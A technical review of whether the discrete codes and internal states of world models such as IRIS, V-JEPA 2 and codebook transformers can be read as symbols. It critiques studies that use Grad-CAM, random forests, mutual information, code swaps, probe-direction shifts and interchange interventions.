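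Mixing the variables makes some tasks easier and others harder. If a representation stores $z_1$ and the product $z_1 z_2$, a task whose answer is $z_1 z_2$ becomes simpler because that value is already stored. A task whose answer is $z_2$ becomes harder because the network must multiply the two stored values to recover it. When the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, these gains and losses cancel exactly, so every invertible recoding is equally good on average. Low error and a preference for simplicity are then not enough to identify the original variables.

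This changes if simple tasks are more common. In the main theorem, each task is drawn by first choosing a maximum degree, with every degree from 1 to $d$ having positive probability, and then choosing uniformly among the functions up to that degree. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the best representation recovers the hidden variables up to order and sign, so each component is one of the $z_i$ or its negative. This is nearly ideal for someone reading codes, who only has to work out which variable each component represents.

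The theorem needs tasks of degree 1, in which the answer is itself a hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues show why by recoding three variables as $z_1$, $z_1 z_2$ and $z_1 z_3$. Without degree-1 tasks, this recoding is just as simple as the original. They think such cases are rare with more variables, but have not proved it.

Three two-valued variables are exactly enough for the ball. Let $z_1$ be the direction and let $z_2$ and $z_3$ number the cells from 1 to 4 in binary order. The recoding keeps the direction and replaces the cell number with $u$, which counts cells from the wall behind the ball. This means $u$ equals the cell number if the ball is moving right and 5 minus the cell number if it is moving left. The ball then needs only two rules. If $u$ is less than 4, add 1 and keep the direction. If $u$ is 4, set it to 2 and reverse the direction. These rules are simpler than the four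 textbook operators and just as accurate, although no single code gives the ball's cell. A network biased toward simple solutions could plausibly learn this recoding, and a researcher looking for the code that means "cell 3" would not find one.

The theorem also depends on the network's architecture. It holds if the functions that are simple for the network are also the ones that are simple in terms of the hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues show that otherwise the best representation may mix the variables. In small experiments, they replaced some of the networks' standard activation functions with linear and quadratic ones, which suit polynomials and the motion of objects. The modified networks predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects better at sizes and speeds outside the training range. This fits the theory but does not establish that the networks had recovered the hidden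 variables.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the codes of world models. The theorem describes the best solution to an idealised problem with infinitely many tasks, and training may not find that solution. Next-frame prediction might count as many tasks at once, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for text prediction. They are less hopeful about reconstruction, because a network can often reconstruct its input by copying it, without learning a useful representation. The encoder in IRIS learns its codes largely through reconstruction, although the codebook prevents it from copying the image outright. The assumption that every combination of hidden values occurs can also easily fail. Footage of the moving ball, for instance, lacks two of its eight states.

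## Observation: what the codes of trained world models stand for

Theory leaves open which of the many possible codings a trained network ends up with. The most direct way to find out is to run the network on many images, record the codes it produces, and check whether particular codes occur with particular objects. Two studies have done this for IRIS, and a third added discrete codes to V-JEPA 2, whose latents are continuous. In IRIS, a few codes tracked something recognisable but most did not. The evidence from V-JEPA 2 is much weaker than it appears from the statistics.

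### Heatmaps for 512 codes

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, trained an unmodified IRIS with a 512-entry codebook on Crafter, an open-world survival game similar to Minecraft. They then ran the trained agent for 714 episodes, recorded 127,434 transitions, and tried to work out which part of each image produced each code.

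Their tool was Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced mainly for image classifiers. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers showing how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM starts from a score $y$, such as the network's score for "cat", and computes how $y$ would respond to a small change in each cell of each map $A^k$. It averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps:

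$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only places that raise the score. Eaton and colleagues applied the method to one code at a time, masking the others, so that each heatmap would mark the part of the frame that most influenced the choice of that code.

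The team discarded the roughly 90% of heatmaps that were zero everywhere, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the 512 codes. They cropped the bright regions from each remaining frame and passed the crops through ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They used the activations of its last hidden layer as a vector describing each crop. A code's consistency score was the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and the mean of those vectors, where 1 means all the vectors point the same way.

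Most codes scored barely higher than crops picked at random. The exceptions included one code that mostly marked stone, one for grass and one for water. Code 46 repeatedly marked the numbers in the player's inventory. Even the better codes had crops that did not fit. When the team plotted the crops of the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each, only a handful of these codes formed tight clusters. Some formed several clusters, as would happen if one code stood for different things in different frames.

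Objects may correspond to combinations of codes. Eaton and colleagues looked at the two pairs of codes that most often occurred together, and the crops for each pair were very consistent. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of frames, and codes 344 and 424 appeared together in only one episode, where neighbouring frames look alike anyway. They doubted that the readable codes and pairs together would cover even 10% of what the agent encountered.

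They suggest a plausible reason. Training rewards the network for reconstructing the whole image from all its codes together, and the encoder is deep enough for every code position to draw on the entire image, so nothing in training encourages the network to keep an object within one code. Repeating the measurements on a model from *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) could test this. Its encoder processes each 7 by 7 pixel patch separately, so a code can depend only on its own patch.

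### Could the measurements have missed real structure?

Grad-CAM is a doubtful instrument for this job, mainly because it averages the gradients over each map. Suppose there is a single feature map with two cells:

| Feature map | Gradients | Average gradient | Grad-CAM heatmap | Cell-by-cell product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

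In the top row, the left cell raises the score, but the gradients cancel, so the heatmap is blank. In the bottom row, the right cell has no influence on the score, yet it is as bright in the heatmap as the left one. An empty heatmap is therefore poor evidence that nothing in the image mattered, and the 90% that Eaton and colleagues discarded can't be used as evidence for or against the codes.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the averaging problem and proposed using the cell-by-cell product instead. They proved that for networks ending in one fully connected layer, this product shows exactly which locations raised the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the problem on a classifier they trained with the bottom 24% of the image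 disconnected from its output. The disconnected strip accounted for about 22% of the Grad-CAM heatmap's magnitude, while HiResCAM gave it exactly zero. HiResCAM was also imperfect, since it blanked out 61% of the image. Grad-CAM had passed earlier sanity checks, so passing them is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

The method is also harder to apply to codes than to a classifier. A classifier has an obvious score for each class, but the codebook lookup has no useful gradient, and Eaton and colleagues do not say what score they used instead.

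The comparison network, ResNet50, may also have been a poor tool for comparing the crops. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested what such networks rely on by removing one kind of information at a time. A ResNet50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Small crops from a low-resolution game contain few of the contours found in photographs, so two pictures of the same Crafter object might get quite different vectors. However, Eaton and colleagues also inspected random samples of crops by eye and found that most codes had no clear theme. That check depends on Grad-CAM but not on ResNet50.

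Both of these faults would probably make codes look less consistent than they are. A different one works the other way. If $n$ vectors of equal length have an average pairwise similarity of $\rho$, their average similarity to their own mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.87 for two crops and 0.71 for a thousand. Rare codes therefore score higher simply because they are rare, which may explain why some of the best-scoring codes rank so high. The minimum of 500 crops in the cluster plot removes most of this effect.

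The model in Eaton's study may itself have been weak. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024) tested their earlier model, IRIS, on Crafter. With 16 codes per frame, IRIS failed to reproduce the most difficult 1% of frames accurately and earned an average return of 4.4 after a million frames of play. With 64 codes it earned 5.5, and their newer design earned 7.7. The number of heatmaps in Eaton's study implies that its model also used 16 codes per frame. If those codes left out a cow, no analysis could find a code for it.

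Eaton and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation alone is not enough to make a network interpretable. One good counterexample would establish that, and they probably have one, unless their Grad-CAM results are almost completely misleading. They also suggest that vector quantisation is fundamentally insufficient, but the evidence for this is weaker because they studied one model in one game and used only one method to locate what a code responds to.

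### Atari games with known object positions

*On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from RWTH Aachen University, avoids both Grad-CAM and the photograph-trained network. Lu trained IRIS on *Breakout*, *Chopper Command*, *Demon Attack* and *Pong*, and recorded 100 episodes of each. The agents scored about as well as the original IRIS agents, with 72 points against 84 in *Breakout* and higher scores in two games, so the models were reasonably good. The tool OCAtari read the true position of every object from the game's memory.

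Lu hypothesized that each property of an object, such as the ball's position, can be determined from the codes at a fixed set of code positions. If so, a person could write rules about the ball by looking only at those code positions. Lu tried to find them in two ways, here called the clustering method and the forest method.

The clustering method begins by collecting frames that differ in only one property. For the ball in *Breakout*, these were frames with the paddle and the bricks in the same place and the ball somewhere else. Two such frames still usually had different codes at nearly every position, so Lu needed to ignore the changes that did not matter. Lu assumed that codes with nearby codebook vectors affect the image similarly, and sorted the vectors into clusters, typically 25 to 37.

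To choose a clustering algorithm, Lu built a tool that replaces the codes of one frame with those of another, one position at a time, and redraws the image with the decoder after each swap. If the clustering is good, a swap between clusters should visibly change the object, and a swap within a cluster should change almost nothing. Lu graded each algorithm by eye on a scale from 0 to 4. The best one averaged about 3.5 for *Breakout* and *Pong* but 1.4 for *Demon Attack*. Lu then counted how often each code position changed cluster between frames of the same group, and treated positions with above-average counts as relevant to the property.

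The forest method uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Lu trained forests on 80% of the frames to predict an object's coordinates from a frame's 16 codes, and tested them on the rest. Lu then measured how much a forest relies on each code position, called its permutation importance, by shuffling only the codes at that position among the test frames and recording how much the prediction error rose.

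The table below gives the positions each method picked. Positions run from 0 to 15, row by row from the top left of the 4 by 4 grid.

| Property | Clustering method | Forest, all frames | Forest, selected groups of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 | 8 |
| *Chopper Command*, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 |
| *Demon Attack*, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
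| *Pong*, player's paddle | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| *Pong*, opponent's paddle | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

The methods share no positions for the first three properties. The two versions of the forest method also disagree with each other everywhere except in *Breakout*. Lu attributes this to the selected frames being too similar for those forests to generalise well.

The results are most encouraging for *Pong*. The clustering method places the player's paddle, which moves up and down near the right edge of the screen, at positions 3, 7, 11 and 15, the right-hand column of the grid. It correctly places the opponent's paddle in the two left-hand columns, and the forest trained on all frames agrees with it on both paddles. When an object never leaves its own strip of the screen, the codes for that strip seem to carry much of the information about it.

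The results for the ball in *Breakout* are hard to interpret. According to a footnote in the thesis, position 8 is also the most important position for predicting the paddle. An agent that plays well keeps its paddle near the ball's path, so a forest could estimate the ball's horizontal position from a code that mostly reflects the paddle. If so, the association between position 8 and the ball is real but comes from how the agent plays, and it would disappear if the paddle moved at random.

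Both methods have other weaknesses. IRIS shrinks each frame to 64 by 64 pixels, which reduces the *Breakout* ball from 2 by 4 pixels to roughly one. The ball becomes a smudge whose shape and colour vary slightly depending on where it falls on the pixel grid. Lu found that many code changes reflected the smudge's appearance rather than the ball's position, but the clustering method counts all of these changes as relevant.

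Lu never reports how accurate the forests were, and a position's importance to a forest that predicts badly is weak evidence of where the information is. Low importance can also be misleading. If two positions always carry the same information, a forest can still use one when the codes at the other are shuffled, so both may look unimportant. Lu describes the codes as categories but gave each forest only 16 inputs, one per position, and the software's standard forests treat such inputs as ordinary numbers. A tree would then split the codes by whether they are below 200, for example, although the numbering of a codebook is arbitrary. This makes the pattern harder to learn and the importance scores less reliable.

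Lu concludes that the forest results support the hypothesis but need further validation. This seems generous, because the hypothesis is that a small set of positions is sufficient, and ranking positions by importance doesn't test that. The thesis proposes a better experiment for future work, training predictors on only the selected positions and measuring how well they do.

### One code, several details

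Lu also examined how individual codes affect the image by replacing one code of a real frame, decoding both versions and subtracting one image from the other. Putting code 191 at position 8 in a *Breakout* frame moved the paddle. In a second frame, the same code at the same position also changed the ball, and in a third it changed the ball in a different place.

So one code can affect several objects, and its effect depends on the other 15 codes. Conversely, changing one property of one object usually required changing several codes together. This resembles the scrambled coding of the ball on four cells, where neither code alone revealed the direction, but here it occurred in a trained network.

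Then Lu filled all 16 positions with codes that had never occurred in the recordings. The decoder still produced a plausible *Breakout* screen. Lu suspects that the decoder supplies most of the picture and the codes only make small adjustments. This would explain why looking for a "wall" or "brick" code can fail even when the reconstructions look excellent, since things that are nearly always there don't need codes.

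The evidence is a few example images from one game, so we can't tell how common such codes are. But it agrees with Eaton's results, which came from a different game and method, and could explain them. If a code's effect depends on its neighbours, crops collected for that code across thousands of frames will look like a mixture.

A dictionary with one entry per code is unlikely to work for IRIS, because a rule about the ball would have to mention several codes at once. Lu advises against using an ordinary vector-quantised autoencoder to learn symbolic representations.

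### Eight symbols for V-JEPA 2

A researcher can add discrete codes to a trained model that has none. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) does this with V-JEPA 2, which represents a video clip as a set of continuous vectors and has no decoder to turn them back into images. Liu froze the model and trained a small quantiser on its output for 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. The quantiser projects each vector from 1,024 dimensions to 256 and assigns it to the nearest of eight codebook entries, here called symbols. Each video gives 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames, and the video's overall symbol is the one assigned to the most vectors.

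Liu compared three pairs of activities, each meant to differ in one physical respect: grip for archery and bowling, object shape for kite flying and high jumping, and rhythm for marching and archery. Symbol 5 was the most common symbol in all five activities, so the differences lie in the few videos that got another one. Liu's charts give approximate shares, which correspond to these counts for ten videos per activity:

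| Comparison | Videos with symbol 5 | Reported mutual information | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 10 and 9 | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 |
| Kite flying and high jumping | 9 and 10 | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 |
| Marching and archery | 7 and 10 | 0.117 bits | below 0.0000000001 |

Mutual information measures how much the symbol $S$ reveals about the activity $L$:

$$I(S;L) = \sum_{s,l} p(s,l)\,\log\frac{p(s,l)}{p(s)\,p(l)}.$$

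The mutual information between symbol and activity is zero if the symbol reveals nothing about the activity. For two equally common activities, its maximum is 1 bit, reached when the symbol always identifies the activity. Recalculating from the shares gives 0.036 and 0.117 only with natural logarithms, so these figures are in nats. In bits they are 0.052 and 0.169. Both are small. Someone guessing between archery and bowling from the symbol alone would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For marching and archery, the figure is 65%.

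How can such small differences have such tiny p-values? A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference, and it depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the effect. For one standard test, the relationship is exact. The test statistic is

$$G = 2N\,I,$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $I$ is the mutual information in nats. With two symbols and two activities, $G$ has to exceed about 6.6 for the result to be significant at the 1% level. If $I$ is 0.036, then 20 observations give $G = 1.4$ and 320 give $G = 23$. The symbols are equally uninformative in both cases.

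What counts as an observation therefore matters, and Liu describes it in two ways. The methods section assigns one symbol to each video, but the list of caveats says the tests count every patch and warns that patches from the same video are not independent. The published p-value fits neither description. It does come out at 0.000119 if each of the ten videos per activity is counted 16 times, which is the number of frames Liu sampled from each video, but this repetition adds no information.

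Counting each video once removes the significance. In the comparison of archery and bowling, 19 of the 20 videos have symbol 5 and one has symbol 4. The mutual information is 0.036 whichever activity that one video belongs to, so shuffling the labels at random would always give the same result. The same is true of kite flying and high jumping. For marching and archery, three videos differ from the rest, and all three show marching. If the labels were shuffled at random, the chance of all three landing in the same activity would be 21%.

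Some of Liu's other statistics add no further support. The paper reports divergences between the symbol distributions of 0.190 for two of the comparisons and 0.343 for the third, but these are the square roots of the mutual information figures, give or take rounding. It also reports that the mutual information was millions of times higher than for random noise. The noise gave practically zero, and the ratios match the result of dividing the mutual information by 0.00000001, a constant Liu added to avoid dividing by zero.

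### Whose structure is it?

Even with better data, the source of the symbols would still be in question. Liu argues that because the encoder is frozen and the quantiser has no labels, any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely to V-JEPA 2's pre-trained representations". This is partly right. Once trained, the quantiser is a fixed function of the encoder's output, so it cannot add information about the activity. If the symbols distinguish marching from archery, the encoder's vectors must too.

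Some of the symbolic structure may come from the quantiser rather than the data, as Liu concedes in the discussion. A quantiser with two entries will split a perfectly even spread of points into two groups. The results also depended heavily on how Liu set up the quantiser. Two of the three training configurations collapsed to almost no active codes. In an earlier version, which averaged the patches of each frame, the comparison of archery and bowling had a p-value of 0.357.

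Information in the encoder's output may also not be something the encoder learned. Liu points out that archery tends to take place outdoors and bowling indoors. An encoder with random weights would pass on some of that difference. The natural control is to repeat the procedure with an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2, or with the raw pixels, and see whether the symbols do any worse. This matters because untrained language models passed an alignment test in the work of Sutter and colleagues. Liu instead fed random noise to the trained model, which does not test whether the information was learned.

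### From association to use

Observational studies can show that a code is associated with an object, how consistently, and whether the pattern holds across episodes. A code with no stable association is a poor candidate for a symbol in a rule. But an association does not show that the network uses the code to make predictions.

A code can correlate with something in the world without the model's predictions depending on that code. This is clearest in V-JEPA 2, whose training ended before Liu's symbols existed. Its predictions could not depend on a symbol even if that symbol picked out marching perfectly. A connection is more likely in IRIS, because its transformer receives the codes as input. But the transformer might still treat two codes alike when they decode to different smudges, or get the ball's position from a combination of codes that nobody has examined. Models such as DreamerV2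 also have a continuous state alongside the codes, so a correlation between their states and the objects in Crafter would be even weaker evidence that the predictions depend on the codes.

Lu's code swaps do not settle this either, because Lu passed the changed codes to the decoder and never to the transformer. Code 191 moves the paddle on the screen, but the swaps do not test whether it changes where the transformer predicts the ball will go. Testing that requires altering the transformer's input or internal state and observing its predictions, as *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did with IRIS.

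## Intervention: what happens when codes and internal states are changed

If a code matches the ball's direction in every recorded frame, we cannot tell from recordings whether the transformer relies on the code or on earlier frames, because both indicate the same direction. Changing only the code makes the two disagree, and the next prediction then shows which one the transformer relies on.

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) examined models that produce a series of internal vectors, meant as a kind of visual imagination, before answering a question about an image. Making all these vectors identical, or in one model replacing them with random noise, barely changed the quality of the answers.

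### Swapping one code between two runs

An interchange intervention controls the change by copying in a value that the network produced on another input. In the example of the ball on four cells, one code represents the ball's cell and another its direction. The rule to test is that a ball heading left moves one cell left, unless it is in cell 1.

1. Run the network on a source input, a ball at (2, L), and store its direction code.
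2. Run it on a base input, a ball at (3, R). With no edit it predicts (4, R).
3. Run the base again, but put the stored direction code in place of the base's own. Leave the cell code alone.
4. Compare the prediction with what the rule gives for a ball at (3, L), which is (2, L).

These two inputs make a good test because each way of failing gives a different prediction. If the network does not use the direction code, it still predicts (4, R). If the edit also carries over the source's cell, the network predicts (1, L). Only a network that takes the direction from the source and the cell from the base predicts (2, L).

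The scrambled coding described earlier fails this test, as it should. In that coding, the base has the codes c and q, and the source has a and q. Copying the second code from the source changes nothing, so the prediction stays at (4, R). Copying the first makes the base identical to the source, so the prediction becomes (1, L). Neither copy changes only the direction, so neither code can represent the direction.

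One correct step after an edit may not be enough to show that a rule is faithful. Suppose a network moves the ball according to its direction code but computes the next direction from a continuous vector. After the swap, the ball moves from cell 3 to cell 2, as the rule predicts. But the vector still holds "right", so the ball then returns to cell 3 instead of moving to the predicted cell 1. *Compact but Moving* (2026) studies whether edits to recurrent world models stay effective as the model runs on. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires the model to run for 12 steps after a single edit, without further help, and match what a simulator produces for the altered situation. The model must also preserve whatever the edit was not supposed to change.

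Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the edit may have been made in the wrong place. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) copied internal states from one run of a small two-layer transformer to another. In the versions trained to keep their explanations and answers consistent, the prediction followed the copied state in 73–89% of cases when the state was copied after the first layer. It never did when the state was copied after the last layer, because the network had already computed its prediction by then.

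### A code for each state of a machine

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tried code swaps on a transformer whose environment they knew completely. The environment was a finite-state machine with 100 states, each leading to ten randomly chosen others with equal probability. The transformer received sequences of states written as two-digit numbers, with no images or actions, and predicted the next digit.

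The team added codebooks to a trained four-layer transformer. One version had a codebook after every attention head (which moves information between positions in the sequence), and another also had them after the MLP blocks (which process each position separately). Each codebook replaces the vector it receives with the sum of the $k$ most similar codes. The team then trained the whole network further to adjust to the codebooks, and measured how often the states it generated followed one another legally. Picking states at random would produce a legal transition 10% of the time.

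| Codebooks after | Codes in use at once, per codebook | Legal transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version in the third row, which is the easiest to read and by far the worst at the task. In its last three MLP blocks they found codes that respond to particular states. For example, code 2543 in one block responds to the 0 in state 40. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, set to detect the same share of the state's occurrences, the figure was 70.5%. Some codes responded to several states, which tended to have similar successors. This resembles merging interchangeable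 states in a finite-state machine, although the states here had similar futures rather than identical ones.

To test whether the network uses the codes, the team replaced the active ones with codes for a different state and let the network finish its prediction. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the new prediction and the one appropriate to the target state. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

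$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Tamkin and colleagues divided it by its value before the edit, so a score of 1 means the swap achieved nothing and 0 means the network predicts exactly as if it were in the target state. Over 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction nearly all the way to the target. Codes for a state together with the digit after it worked even better. Swapping the codes in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect. These scores are average distances, so they do not give the share of individual swaps that succeeded.

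This is good evidence that the codes carry the state, because the measure tests whether the prediction reached a specified target, not just whether it changed. However, the states of this machine have no parts, whereas an Atari frame contains a ball, a paddle and a score. Testing a rule about the ball requires an edit that moves only the ball. Swapping the codes in every MLP block is like copying both of the ball's codes at once, which would work just as well with the scrambled coding.

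The team also retrained the network to obtain these codes. When they kept the original weights fixed and trained only the attention codebooks, legal transitions fell from 96.4% to 58.5%. Rules written in these codes would therefore describe the retrained network, and applying them to the original would require separate evidence that the two networks work alike.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested language models by activating codes associated with a topic and counting how often the generated text mentioned it. In a model with 410 million parameters, the share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the share mentioning songs rose from 20% to 85%. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition, but that is enough to detect effects this large. The Stanford AI Lab reported in a post that many codes in this larger model looked uninterpretable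 at a glance.

Later work keeps sparse internal codes but looks for other ways to get them. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) builds on codebook features but objects that they slow the network down and that the evidence for their readability was mostly qualitative. The team that developed codebook features measured a 69% loss of speed in the 410-million-parameter model, or 51.5% with a faster search for the nearest codes. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) contrasts codebooks, which become part of the network, with sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that convert a network's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and back again.

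### Shifting the internal state of IRIS

Zhang intervened on a world model trained on games, in a study that covers IRIS and DIAMOND on *Breakout* and *Pong*. DIAMOND has no discrete codes and generates each frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang first trained probes on 10,000 frames per game to predict object positions from the models' internal states. The table gives $R^2$ for linear probes on *Breakout*, at each model's best layer. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

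| What the probe received | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The paddle and the score are as easy to read from the pixels as from either model, so those columns show no benefit from the models' learning. The ball column is more informative, but the control is weak. With shuffled labels, a probe that did not overfit would score about 0 by guessing the average, so scores near −0.5 mean that the probes were fitting noise. This problem is probably worst with raw pixels, since a 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, more than the number of frames. With more data or a better-regularised probe, the ball's position may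 be quite easy to read from pixels.

The IRIS encoder alone gave a probe score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles positions and the transformer handles change over time. That may be right, but the probes tested only for the ball's position in the current frame, which the transformer receives as input. They did not test whether the transformer represents the ball's speed or next position.

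Zhang then shifted the internal state $h$ halfway through the IRIS transformer along the direction $\hat w$ that the probe had learned,

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w ,$$

and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted codes before and after. This divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\big(P(x)/Q(x)\big)$, is zero if the prediction stays the same and positive if it changes in any way. For the ball and the paddle in *Breakout*, the correlation between the size of the shift and the divergence was about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the transformer uses these representations.

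Almost any direction should give a correlation this high, provided the later layers respond to it. KL divergence has its minimum at a shift of zero, so for a small shift of size $\alpha$ it grows roughly as $c\alpha^2$, where $c$ depends on the direction. For shifts spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or about 0.97. Directions could still differ in $c$, so a useful control would compare the probe's direction with random directions of equal length, but Zhang reports no such comparison.

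The size of the effect doesn't help much either. At the largest shift Zhang quotes, 40 units, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If these are in nats, they are roughly the divergences between a fair coin and coins that land heads 53% and 63% of the time. Zhang takes the sixteenfold gap as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But 40 units along one probe's direction may represent a much longer movement on the screen than 40 units along another's, depending on the size of each probe's weights.

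More importantly, the prediction can change without the ball's predicted position changing. The shift might blur the bricks, for example. One could test this directly by choosing $\alpha$ so that the probe's estimate of the ball's position moves, say, eight pixels to the right, then decoding the predicted frame and checking whether the ball moved by that amount and the paddle stayed put. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along one direction is a coarse intervention.

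In a separate experiment, Zhang replaced each of a frame's 16 codes in turn with zeros, an average vector or a random codebook entry. Unlike Lu's code swaps, these edits reached the transformer. The code at position 0, in the top left corner where *Breakout* shows the score and bricks, mattered most. Replacing it produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted codes. The positions' order of importance was almost the same for all three kinds of replacement.

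So the transformer does depend on its codes, and on some positions far more than others, but it is less clear why. Zhang claims in the abstract that codes containing game objects matter most, but position 0 is also the first code of each frame in the sequence, which may explain some of its influence. Zhang also reports a correlation between a code's importance and "ball distance" of about 0.56 in *Breakout* and 0.13 in *Pong*. Read literally, this means that codes further from the ball mattered more, which would count against the claim.

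### The dispute over illusions

Zhang's shifts are edits that change a state along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. The best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search, uses training to find a direction along which copying from source to base changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can succeed along a direction that the network does not use.

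Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals $x$. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is 0 for every input, so only the third carries the input to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying the third unit from the source gives the correct output, 5. Copying along the direction that mixes the first two units equally gives the same output. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the edit spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit produces this output by changing two units that contribute nothing when the network runs normally.

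Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John is handing milk to somebody, the model scores "Mary" higher than "John" as the next word. The researchers edited the model's information about which name came first, reversing it to make "John" score higher. They did this in an MLP block and in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name tends to score higher.

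| What the edit copied | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying one direction in the MLP block has a sizeable effect, although copying the entire block has none of the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that doesn't affect the block's output is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random ones.

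Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued mainly that good explanations also fail the check for a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, for example, the third unit's own direction has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the edit gives 1.8 instead of 5.

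This objection partly succeeds. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the check scores the good direction lower. But the figures depend on scale. Makelov and colleagues copy along the line that the remaining part defines, which in effect stretches that part back to unit length. With this step, the output is 5 for both directions and the check flags neither. Wu and colleagues expected the step to strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the objection. With or without this step, the check cannot pick out the third unit here. Makelov and colleagues noted that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer makes the units exchange roles. They argued that the same move in a real network would mean mixing activations from different components.

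The two groups obtained nearly the same measurements on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of predictions by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP block. They regard the 4% as a null result and point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that networks often spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if changing it removes half of the preference, even if that alone cannot flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. That criticism seems fair, but it does not apply to the GPT-2 Small experiment, which used new names and sentences for testing.

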